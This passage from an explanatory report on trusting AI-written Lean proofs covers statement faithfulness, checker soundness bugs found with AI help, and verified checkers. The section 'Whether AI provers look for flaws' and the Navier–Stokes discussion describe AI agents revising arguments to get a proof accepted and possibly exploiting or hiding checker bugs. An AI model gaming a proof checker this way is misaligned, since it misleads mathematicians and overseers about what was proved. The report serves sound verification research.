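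Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups raises the same problem for a finished theorem. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, as primes are of whole numbers. The classification lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The theorem takes about five lines in Tau Ceti, the library in which AI systems write all the code. Its file imports more than 250,000 lines, and by Buzzard's count about 5,600 of those contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked their definitions carefully.

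He considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. Consider a much smaller classification, that every prime is either 2 or odd. If someone misdefines "odd" as "leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4", the theorem cannot be proved, because 3 is a prime that is neither 2 nor "odd". But a proof would not reveal the mistake if "odd" were misdefined as "is a whole number", because the theorem would then be trivially true.

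Similarly, if the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The claim that the list is complete would then be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But if one of the definitions were too broad, the claim would be easier to prove. Someone who reads the 5,600 lines should therefore look mainly for definitions that are too broad.

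### How many of OpenAI's 722 papers have a checked theorem

In a large enough batch of results, even finding the right statement takes work. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 form 372 families. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. The same article reports that the model that produced them had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company is sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" but gives no number.

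Others' figures differ, mostly because they measure different things. Buzzard's 45 percent is the share of papers, about 325, that came with some Lean code. He also counts 290 theorems with Lean code. Both figures can be right, since papers in the same family may share a theorem. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a figure of about 42 percent from the repository, which is the share of main results with a formal version. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that about half of the results appeared without full verification. If this means that the other half were fully verified, it is hard to reconcile with the other counts, and it may be just a round number.

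Buzzard's figures suggest that the Lean code states the paper's main theorem in about 250 of the 290 cases. He found that in the other 38 or so, the code doesn't state the theorem, let alone prove it, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were incomplete and included whatever it had.

Buzzard's example is paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which he calls an impressive achievement but not the conjecture. The repository keeps the statement of this corollary in a folder of challenges for Comparator. If Comparator accepts the code, that confirms a proof of the corollary. Only someone who also reads the paper will notice that the code does not prove the conjecture. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer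 (2026) suspected that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis also leaves out the paper's main result.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that formalization works. All three withdrawals came from one error, and since more than half of the papers had no Lean code, a single error would probably have fallen among them by chance. A better reason to expect fewer errors in the formalized papers is that Lean's kernel checks their proofs, though this applies only to statements that appear in the code.

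According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. The same article quotes Alex Townsend of Cornell University, who thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Buzzard looked at 30 papers in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant, and only one had a formal check.

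### A checked theorem beside an unchecked paper

Even when the code proves the main theorem, its proof may not be the one in the paper. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. It included a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two proofs don't correspond. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

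If Hansen is right, the theorem is as secure as its formal statement. But the Lean check gives no support to the written proof, and a mathematician who studies that proof may be studying an argument with a gap. Bastounis and colleagues separate two tasks that people tend to confuse. The first is to obtain some Lean proof of a statement that people have already translated correctly. The second is to translate a whole text so that each definition and step in Lean matches the original. An AI system can succeed at the first by changing the argument wherever it fails, as agents do when they revise false lemmas.

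People can also misdescribe a faithful formal theorem. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. The company presented this as part of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five physicists assessed the material. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post at Columbia University, says that for the central claim they mainly checked that the Lean code agrees with the prose claims.

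An earlier post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the theorem is about "weak existence", which the official problem description accepts only if the proof also establishes properties of the resulting theory. Roughly, a weak existence proof takes a sequence of approximations and shows that a subsequence converges to a limit. Any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has a convergent subsequence, but this doesn't tell you what the limit is, or even whether it is zero. The posts are openly hostile to OpenAI, but anyone can check the objection by comparing the formal theorem with the official description. If the objection is right, the Lean code and its prose version agree with each other, but neither matches the press release.

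### What people do to check a statement

The oldest remedy is to use definitions that experts have already reviewed. It worked for the Riemann Hypothesis because the statement came from Mathlib. Lean's benchmark, Lean Eval, mostly accepts problems that people can state with existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of additions, which keeps the reading short but excludes much of modern mathematics. An Axiom staff member told Mehta that algebraic geometry was largely missing from formal mathematics until the company's agents translated the Stacks Project. A statement that uses the Stacks definitions may be only a few lines long, but its reader relies on definitions that AI agents wrote.

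Putting the statement in a separate file helps people find what they have to read. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI's release of 1 August covered ten results in 249 pages, with a Lean certificate for each result. A reader can learn what the kernel accepted from the formal statements and their definitions, without first reading the 249 pages.

The same text can still change meaning when a library changes. If a new version of Mathlib defined `Odd` differently, a file that mentions odd numbers might still compile but state something else. Lean Eval currently supports two versions of Lean, each with its own copy of Mathlib. According to the documentation, the automatic tests confirm that the problem statements compile with both versions but do not compare their meanings.

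People can also test a statement by deriving known facts from it. The version of Fermat's Last Theorem with c < a should imply that 3³ + 4³ is different from 5³. It doesn't, because 5 is not smaller than 3 or 4, and anyone who tries the derivation will discover the reversed condition. Trying the smallest values exposes the error in Buzzard's original version. Such tests take little effort, and an agent can run many of them. Each one detects only the errors that affect it, so a wrong definition can pass a hundred tests if it agrees with the right one in every case they cover.

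Another method is to translate the formal statement back into prose. A language model that hasn't seen the original reads the Lean code and describes it in English, and a mathematician compares the description with what they meant. People who can't read Lean can then do the check, but they depend on the translator. It might translate Buzzard's false statement as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". This is accurate, but a reader who starts the natural numbers at 1 would approve it, because "natural numbers" has the same ambiguity in English that caused the error.

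### Finding the definitions that matter

In a large project, the first difficulty is knowing which definitions to read. Yanahama and Sannai's program Lean Atlas, released in 2026, finds them automatically. It uses the fact that a theorem's proof can't change what the theorem states.

The lemma that the sum of two odd numbers is even mentions `Odd` and `Even` in its statement, so a wrong definition of either would change its meaning. Its proof uses `two_mul`, but the lemma would mean the same if the proof used something else. Lean Atlas therefore starts from a theorem the user selects and follows every dependency in its statement. When it reaches a definition, it also follows everything inside it, because a definition's content can affect the meaning of whatever uses it. It ignores whatever appears only in proofs. If all the remaining items and the Lean and Mathlib definitions beneath them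 are correct, then the selected theorem means what it should.

Yanahama and Sannai tried this on theorems from six Lean projects. For each theorem, they counted how many of the project's definitions and lemmas it depended on, and how many of those a person still had to review. The counts include the theorem itself. The last column gives one theorem from each project.

| Project | Subject | Average reduction | Items for one theorem, before and after |
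|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeNumberTheoremAnd | How primes are distributed | 99% | 309 → 1 |
| Carleson | Convergence of Fourier series | 96.2% | 1,963 → 5 |
| Brownian Motion | Random motion | 94.4% | 227 → 14 |
| PhysLib | Theoretical physics | 69.0% | 196 → 94 |
| FLT | Milestones towards Fermat's Last Theorem | 59.8% | 25 → 16 |
| XMSS | Security of digital signatures | 27.3% | 45 → 22 |

The reduction is largest where a long proof leads to a theorem about familiar objects. The theorem in the first row is about primes and uses only Mathlib's definitions, so the reader has to check only its statement. The XMSS project, which Yanahama and Sannai wrote themselves, consists mostly of new definitions that build on one another, and almost all of them affect what the theorems mean.

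A smaller percentage reduction doesn't always mean more reading. The program leaves between 8 and 22 items for each XMSS theorem, whereas one of the Carleson theorems, with a reduction of 91.2 percent, still has 105. Yanahama and Sannai did not measure how long people take to review the remaining items, and one difficult definition can take longer to review than fifty easy ones. The reduction for Axiom's classification, from 250,000 lines to 5,600, is almost 98 percent, but 5,600 lines of group theory are still a lot to read.

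The method also depends on which theorems are selected. It removes lemmas that can't affect the selected theorem's meaning, even if those lemmas are badly misstated. This is harmless for someone who only wants the final result. But people may cite any lemma in a reference library, so every lemma has to be selected and the program can remove much less.

### Whether people can read what is left

These remedies all assume that a person reading a short formal statement will notice if it is wrong. Experiments with temporal logic, which engineers use to specify how a system should behave over time, suggest that people are worse at this than they think.

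Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested 62 people with and without knowledge of formal methods. Participants judged whether specifications for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid would keep the agent out of harm and let it complete its task. On average, they were right 45 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve what they read, so they did better on valid specifications than on faulty ones. They were about as confident when wrong as when right, and people who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

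*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman et al., 2022) examines the kinds of mistakes people make. In three written surveys and one think-aloud round over two years, students and researchers translated between formulas and English and decided whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. One common mistake was to leave out "always". A formula for "if the door is open, the alarm sounds" applies only to the first moment unless it begins with an operator that means "at all times". Another was to misread "until". In this logic, "the light is red until it is green" requires that the light eventually turns green, but some people thought it could stay red forever.

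Participants made the most errors when translating English into formulas. An AI system can draft the formal statement for them, but people then have to judge the draft, and Siu and colleagues' participants did very badly at a similar task.

Mathematicians who read Lean statements in their own field probably do better. The notation resembles what they already use, and Buzzard says that a Lean expert can usually tell whether a statement matches a paper. Neither experiment let participants use AI tools. Collins's experiment did, but its participants wrote their own statements, so it didn't measure how well they could judge someone else's.

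De Moura expects AI systems to draft statements and people to confirm them, and the tendency to approve is the most worrying finding for that division of work. A draft written by a capable system, with a valid proof attached, is easy to approve too quickly. It may be better to ask reviewers to find the cases most likely to break a statement and work out what happens in each. A reviewer who had to try a = 0 in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem would find the error in seconds.

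## Whether the proof checker can be wrong

A person can read a formal statement correctly and still be misled if the program that accepted its proof has a fault. Under the de Bruijn criterion, people do not have to trust a proof's author, but they still have to trust the kernel and whatever it depends on.

### What an accepted proof relies on

The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to establish what people say it does. Take the lemma that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and suppose someone has already confirmed that the statement is the intended one. The trusted base still has five parts:

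- The logic. If Lean's rules themselves allowed a proof of 2 = 5, a perfect kernel would accept it.
- The kernel. The program has to apply those rules correctly.
- The compiler and supporting code. A compiler translates the official kernel from C++ into instructions for a processor. The kernel also uses a runtime, which manages its memory, and a library for arithmetic with large numbers.
- The hardware. The processor and memory have to carry out those instructions.
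- The procedure. Someone has to run the kernel on the right file, and nothing may alter the file or the answer along the way.

A random hardware error is the least worrying of these, because people can repeat the check on other machines. A fault in the logic would be the worst, because every correct checker for Lean would share it. Mario Carneiro proved on paper that Lean's logic is consistent if a somewhat strengthened version of ordinary set theory is consistent.

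In principle, people could verify every layer. In a September discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), one contributor imagined a proof framework with a verified path down to the hardware, but thought that "we're very far from that". Tools for verifying software usually depend on other tools that nobody has verified. The contributor recommended starting by keeping the checker's code small and writing several checkers independently.

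### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

For years people found very few soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of something false. Breitner writes that this changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. In March a researcher working with Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. The most prominent case in Lean followed in July.

It involved the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have tried to settle for nearly a century. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you keep applying the same rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

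On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and a recent version of nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it. But the proof was invalid and depended on a flaw in Lean's kernel. On 28 July, after the "disproof" had been public for three days, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement from which every other statement follows, and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a repair within an hour of his report and released a corrected version the same day.

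*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes de Moura's account of the bug. De Moura attributes the bug to the program, not to Lean's logic. The kernel omitted a check, but an earlier stage of Lean performs it, so ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug.

Nanoda did perform the missing check, but it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's proof got past both checkers. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, which was fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs at about the same time. De Moura concludes that a second checker still helps, because the proof needed a different bug in each to pass, but that people have to keep both up to date.

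Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and that somebody might find "a new and monstrous bug" tomorrow. The question in his title matters for design because the more kinds of definition a kernel handles by itself, the more code has to be right.

### Six faults in Lean

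The Collatz bug was one of several that people found in Lean that summer, all with the help of AI. The table lists six faults from the release notes and from Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), and a defence that would still have worked against each.

| Repair released | Who found it | Where it was | Defence that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Kernel | Checking an exported proof with Comparator |
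| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Kernel | A current version of nanoda |
| 14 September | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Kernel | Nanoda |
| 14 September | Selsam, with internal models | Kernel | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 14 September | Selsam, with internal models | Runtime | Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime |
| 14 September | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | A compiled library function | Rejecting proofs that rely on compiled code |

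The last two problems were outside the kernel. Trail of Bits, a security company, produced a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that got blue check marks in Lean's editor. The compiled version of a function that cuts pieces out of a text did not always match the function's definition in Lean's logic, so a proof that used compiled code for a calculation could reach a false conclusion. The September release also requires a newer version of the library for large numbers, because older versions have bugs that can make Lean's results unsound in rare cases.

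None of this gives much reason to doubt a proof that a person wrote honestly. According to the September release notes (Lean, 2026), Selsam's three faults all required deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to people who check proofs from a source they don't trust. The repaired kernel also still accepts Mathlib. But Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code, and these are now the proofs people most want to check.

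### Separating the proof from its program

The first defence against a dishonest project is to export its proof, so that a separate checker can read it without running the project's code. Exporting was enough to guard against the bug Hulin found. According to the notes for the 22 July release (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could use that bug only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. Kumar's proof was more serious because the flaw it used could still be exploited after export.

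The second defence, Comparator, needs a short file, reviewed by people, that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator compiles the project in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result. It then checks that the project's theorem and all the definitions in its statement match the reviewed file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the exported proof.

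Suppose a project claims to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but its final theorem has the extra condition c < a. Comparator would report a mismatch with the reviewed statement, no matter how the project displayed its theorem on screen. It would not catch the mistake if the reviewed file also contained it. It also could not catch a false proof that the kernel accepted because of a bug, and Lean (2026) warned on 28 July that Comparator alone did not stop the Collatz exploit. People therefore also need checkers written by other programmers.

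### One in a thousand, twice

The Hindustan Times gives the usual argument for several checkers, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The benefit of a second checker depends heavily on this. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 1,000. Out of a million invalid proofs, the first accepts 1,000. If the second checker's faults are unrelated to the first's, it accepts one of those, so the combined failure rate is one in a million.

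Suppose each checker on its own is just as reliable as before, but a tenth of the proofs that fool the first also fool the second. Then 100 of the million pass both, or one in 10,000. If the second checker is instead a faithful translation of the first, all 1,000 proofs that fool the first pass both, and running the second adds nothing.

Different proof checkers can have the same faults because they share a design. Carneiro's lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, also had the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", because he had ported the faulty code from the official kernel. People who write checkers independently can also make the same mistake when a rule is easy to get wrong.

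The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, gives some evidence of how often checkers accept invalid proofs. In November 2026 it had 36 checkers, including one written in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language. Each receives 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Most, including the official kernel and nanoda, accepted none of the invalid proofs. Six accepted the same invalid proof, though each accepted only two to six of the 97.

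Judging by their names, two pairs among the six checkers are variants of the same program. Even if we count each pair as one checker and use the lower of its two error counts, independent errors would coincide in all four only about one time in 19,000. The calculation is rough because people write these tests around known difficulties, but it still suggests that checkers tend to fail in the same places.

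The numbers also hold only if invalid proofs turn up by accident. Someone trying to cheat can search for the one proof in a million that passes both checkers. The bugs in Lean and nanoda were unrelated, so an accidental mistake would hardly ever have passed both. Kumar's proof passed because its construction exploited both bugs together. Adding another checker makes such a search harder, since the same proof must pass that one too, but multiplying error rates doesn't measure how much harder.

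Adding more checkers does not protect against a fault in the logic, since all of them would correctly apply the same bad rules. One way to address both this problem and bugs in a checker is to prove that the checker never accepts a false statement.

### From a verifying checker to a verified one

Carneiro has worked towards such a proof for years. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes his plan to prove lean4lean correct and to formalize the theory of Lean's logic that the proof depends on. The work exposed one soundness bug early on, but the theory was still unfinished in summer 2026. Breitner reported in December that he had heard rumours of a complete version that AI had produced but nobody had published.

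Breitner didn't want to wait, so on 30 July, two days after the Collatz repair, he described to Claude a different kind of checker, one that is "verifying" rather than "verified". A verified calculator, for example, comes with one proof that its program always multiplies correctly. A verifying calculator has no such proof, but with each answer, such as 12 × 13 = 156, it prints a derivation that someone else can check.

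He asked Claude to start from nanoda's code and add a small proof system for set theory. Every Lean expression would stand for a set. If the checker found that two expressions were equal, it also had to prove that their sets were equal. If it found that 7 is a natural number, it had to prove that the set for 7 belongs to the set of natural numbers.

After a few weeks this checker could process a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use because it had to construct and pass around a set-theoretic statement for every step. It also had to repeat checks that were probably unnecessary for correctness to obtain the facts its proofs required. Breitner called this extra work the "certification tax" and gave up the approach.

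One part of it survived as lean-inductive-models, a tool that Breitner announced on 17 August. Lean users often define a type by listing the ways to build its elements. For instance, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. Such definitions can become very complicated, and the code that handles them had contained the Collatz bug. Breitner's tool rebuilds them from five basic types and proves that the rebuilt versions obey the expected rules. It soon caught two exploits that an OpenAI agent produced from one of the faults Selsam reported. Nanoda also caught both.

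By November Breitner had a verified checker, con-leche, which accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as did nanoda and lean4lean. Unlike con-leche, nanoda has no soundness proof, although ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* credits it with one. People trust nanoda because of how it performs in tests. In the arena, con-leche accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, but it declined to judge three of them and six of the 150 valid ones. It checked Mathlib in 17 minutes of processor time, about half as long as the official kernel.

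### What a soundness proof can establish

Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Stating such a theorem requires a definition of "false" that doesn't refer to the checker. The standard method, which Breitner used in his first attempt, is to interpret Lean's expressions as sets. A true statement becomes a set with one element, and a false statement becomes the empty set. A checker is sound if, whenever it accepts p as a proof of P, the set for p belongs to the set for P. Nothing belongs to the empty set, so a sound checker can't accept a proof of a false statement.

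Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. If someone proved in Lean, with no further assumptions, that a checker able to accept every theorem of Lean's logic never accepts a falsehood, Lean would have proved its own consistency. So a soundness proof written in Lean must either assume something Lean can't prove or cover only part of Lean's logic.

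Carneiro's consistency proof for Lean needs enough sets to interpret all of Lean's types. Ordinary set theory doesn't guarantee that many, because Lean has an endless sequence of ever larger collections of types. The proof therefore also assumes that inaccessible cardinals exist, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from below by the usual operations. Set theorists have studied them for about a century without finding a contradiction. Someone who doubts them has a reason to doubt the strongest parts of Lean's logic, though few theorems in number theory come close to needing them.

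### A shorter thing to trust

A soundness proof is also a formal proof, so some checker has to accept it. The arena uses an export of the con-leche project as one of its test proofs. Twenty-seven of the 36 checkers accepted it, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, and most of the others declined or ran out of time. Con-leche was among the 27, but its acceptance adds almost no evidence that it is sound, because a checker that accepted everything would also accept a proof of its own soundness.

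The export is 669 megabytes, about a ninth the size of Mathlib's, and nobody could read it in that form. As with Alpöge's proof, people can read the theorem and leave the steps to the checkers. If an AI system wrote the steps, the soundness proof could in principle rely on the kind of bug that con-leche is supposed to exclude. But it is one fixed proof, which people can examine for years and recheck with every new checker. Without it, each new theorem would give a prover another chance to exploit a checker's bugs.

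The theorem still has to state the right property. A program that rejects every proof is sound but useless, so users also need evidence that a checker accepts valid proofs, which the arena's tests provide. A mistake in the definition of soundness would be harder to notice. For example, if the definition interpreted `False` as a non-empty set, the theorem would no longer rule out a proof of `False`.

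The theorem also covers only the checker's code, not the computer that runs it. Breitner wrote con-leche in Lean, so it normally runs on Lean's runtime, where Selsam found one of his three faults. Another fault in the runtime could make con-leche accept a false statement without contradicting its soundness theorem. Nanoda is unverified, but it is written in Rust, so a fault in Lean's runtime wouldn't affect it and it could still catch errors that con-leche misses.

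People who use a verified checker don't have to trust thousands of lines of kernel code, but they do have to trust a much shorter definition of soundness, some set theory, and the hardware and software that run the checker. Mathematicians already rely on most of that set theory, and experts can debate the definition in ordinary mathematical terms.

### Whether AI provers look for flaws

A prover whose only goal is an accepted proof would have an incentive to exploit a soundness bug. Once the checker accepts a proof of `False`, every theorem follows in one more step. By comparison, the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem wrote 13 million lines.

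AI systems could evidently take such a shortcut, since models helped find all six faults in the table. But in December Breitner wrote that he had "not yet seen" an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. The cases he knew of were publicity stunts in which a person had made the agent look sneaky.

Breitner is well placed to hear about such attempts, but only if somebody notices and reports them. A failed attempt may go unread in a company's logs. A successful one is easiest to notice when the result is surprising. Mathematicians examined the Collatz "disproof" closely because it contradicted what most of them believed. A false proof of something they believed, such as a routine lemma or the Riemann Hypothesis, would attract less suspicion, and if the theorem happened to be true, nothing would contradict it.

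A proof's length can offer some reassurance that it doesn't exploit a flaw in the checker. An exploit usually makes a proof very short, as in Trail of Bits' version of Fermat's Last Theorem, while the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis still has about 76,000 lines after Sernau's group tried hard to shorten it. But an agent could hide an exploit among thousands of valid lemmas.

A proof that exploits a checker bug would get harder to hide over time, because the exported proof stays unchanged in the archive while the checkers improve. Even if it passes every checker today, anyone who runs the repaired checker on it later will see it fail.

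## Proofs about computer programs

When engineers verify software, the kernel does the same work as for a theorem about primes, but the theorem is about a program. Four things go into the verification:

- The code.
- The specification, a formal statement of what the program has to do. It usually has two parts. The precondition describes the inputs that the program must handle, and the postcondition describes which outputs are acceptable for each of them.
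- Assumptions about the environment, for example that a disk returns the data that the program wrote to it.
- A proof that, under these assumptions, the code produces an acceptable output for every input that meets the precondition.

A test tries a program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input. But the proof only establishes the properties in the specification, which someone has to choose.

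### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output is in order. This function qualifies:

```
def badSort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  simp [badSort]
```

The first line defines a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem is that no number in the output is larger than a number after it. An empty list contains no numbers, so none can be out of order, and the kernel accepts the proof.

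The author forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. It wouldn't help to add that every number in the output must come from the input, because the empty list meets that condition too. Requiring every number in the input to appear in the output would exclude the empty list, but the function could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The right condition is that the output is a rearrangement of the input, which Lean calls `Perm`:

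```
def SortSpec (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

Nobody can prove that `badSort` meets this specification, since an empty list isn't a rearrangement of 3, 1, 2. A real sorting function now needs a nontrivial proof. Insertion sort, for example, takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into its place in a list that is already in order. Its proof needs two lemmas: inserting a number keeps the list in order, and it adds that number without losing any others. Applying both lemmas once per number proves the theorem.

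The new specification allows only one output for each list, but it doesn't limit how long the function can take. A function that tries every rearrangement until it finds one in order also meets the specification, and 20 different numbers have more than two quintillion rearrangements.

### Dangerous mistakes and harmless ones

Preconditions can be wrong too. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a program that searches a sorted list for a number. The program should return the number's first position, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is missing. The paper gives four faulty specifications, each with a different effect on what people can verify.

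| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Forbids repeated numbers, so it excludes 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A verified program may fail on such lists |
| Precondition too loose | Allows unsorted lists such as 3, 2, 3 | A correct binary search fails verification |
| Postcondition too strict | Doesn't allow the answer −1 | A correct program fails verification |
| Postcondition too loose | Allows any position of 20, not just the first | A program that answers 3 instead of 1 passes |

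The two faults in the middle rows are a nuisance, but someone will probably notice them when a good program fails. The other two are dangerous because they let a bad program pass. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) gives an extreme example of the first of these, in which specifications have postconditions that get perfect scores but preconditions that exclude every input the program needs to handle. Any program, even one that does nothing, meets a specification whose precondition excludes every possible input.

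### Why a specification is harder to supervise than a conjecture

The Riemann Hypothesis has not changed since 1859, and experts have vetted its short formal statement ahead of any proof. A specification for a new program, by contrast, has usually had few readers, may be very long, and changes whenever people want the program to do something else.

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated parts of 43 real software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications, or about 63 per project. People reviewed every specification but missed some errors, which were found only when Ye and colleagues let AI agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference code was wrong. This method finds contradictions, but it can't find a consistent specification that describes the wrong behaviour. *Intent Formalization* (2026) similarly reports that automatic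 checks found five faulty specifications or labels that human labelling had missed.

People may also disagree about what a program should do, whereas the truth of a conjecture doesn't depend on what anyone wants. De Moura (2026) points out in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a specification for a voting system or a medical device encodes values, so somebody has to decide what "correct" means.

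Software offers a shortcut that famous conjectures lack, because a slow, simple program can serve as the specification for a fast, complicated one. In his March 2026 slides, de Moura wrote three lines of code that apply a function to every item in a tree. An AI system produced 70 lines containing a more efficient version and a proof that it always gives the same result as the original. Anyone who understands the three lines therefore knows what the efficient version computes.

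### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that already had machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data, and the copies have to stay consistent even if messages get lost or a computer crashes. The protocols that keep them consistent are hard to implement correctly.

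They read the code and tested it, and spent more than eight months searching for protocol bugs in particular. They found 16 bugs:

- **Eleven in the shim layer,** which connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer.
- **Two in specifications.**
- **Three in verification tools.** (The text mentions four at one point, but the full list has three.)
- **None in the protocols.**

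Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Verdi, for instance, deleted its old backup of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. Verified code also caused a crash when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function that prepared the missing entries ran out of stack memory. The function's proof was valid but didn't cover memory use.

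One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. If a network delivers the same request twice, for example "add 1 to the counter", the server should carry it out only once. IronFleet did this correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their understanding of linearizability, the property they had set out to prove, didn't include handling each request exactly once. The two groups of experts disagreed about whether the specification was missing anything.

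The worst tool bug was in a script that ran the verifier. If the underlying prover crashed, the script reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something false.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. Still, the proofs seem to have worked where people applied them. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because a verified component can violate its requirements only if the code has a bug and the specification or verifier has a matching one.

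They also built a tool that tests specifications by disabling random pieces of the code and running the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification may not cover what those pieces did. Replacing a sorting function with `badSort` would be one such test. The tool rediscovered the gap in IronFleet, although in one function it needed about 8,000 attempts on average.

### The theorem about zlib

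In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean. According to de Moura, Claude wrote a readable version, ran it successfully on zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved its main properties. The fourth step, writing a faster version and proving that it behaves identically, was still under way in February. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that the project, named lean-zip, took about 660 Claude Code sessions between February and April.

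The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) returns the original data, at every compression level. Claude chose the size limit to make the proof easier to complete; it does not come from zlib.

On its own, this theorem has a similar weakness to the first sorting specification. It would still be true if `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged. The tests rule this out, and the project has other theorems about parts of the format. The main theorem also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, so it does not apply to a damaged or malicious file from somewhere else.

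A programmer tested lean-zip with such files that spring and reported the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would suggest the code was free of bugs, and had a Claude agent attack it. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. After about 19 hours and 105 million runs, it had found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it had found two other problems.

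The first bug was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A ZIP file's header gives the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that number without checking it. If the header of a 156-byte file gave a size of several exabytes, the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. An attacker could use such a file to shut down a service.

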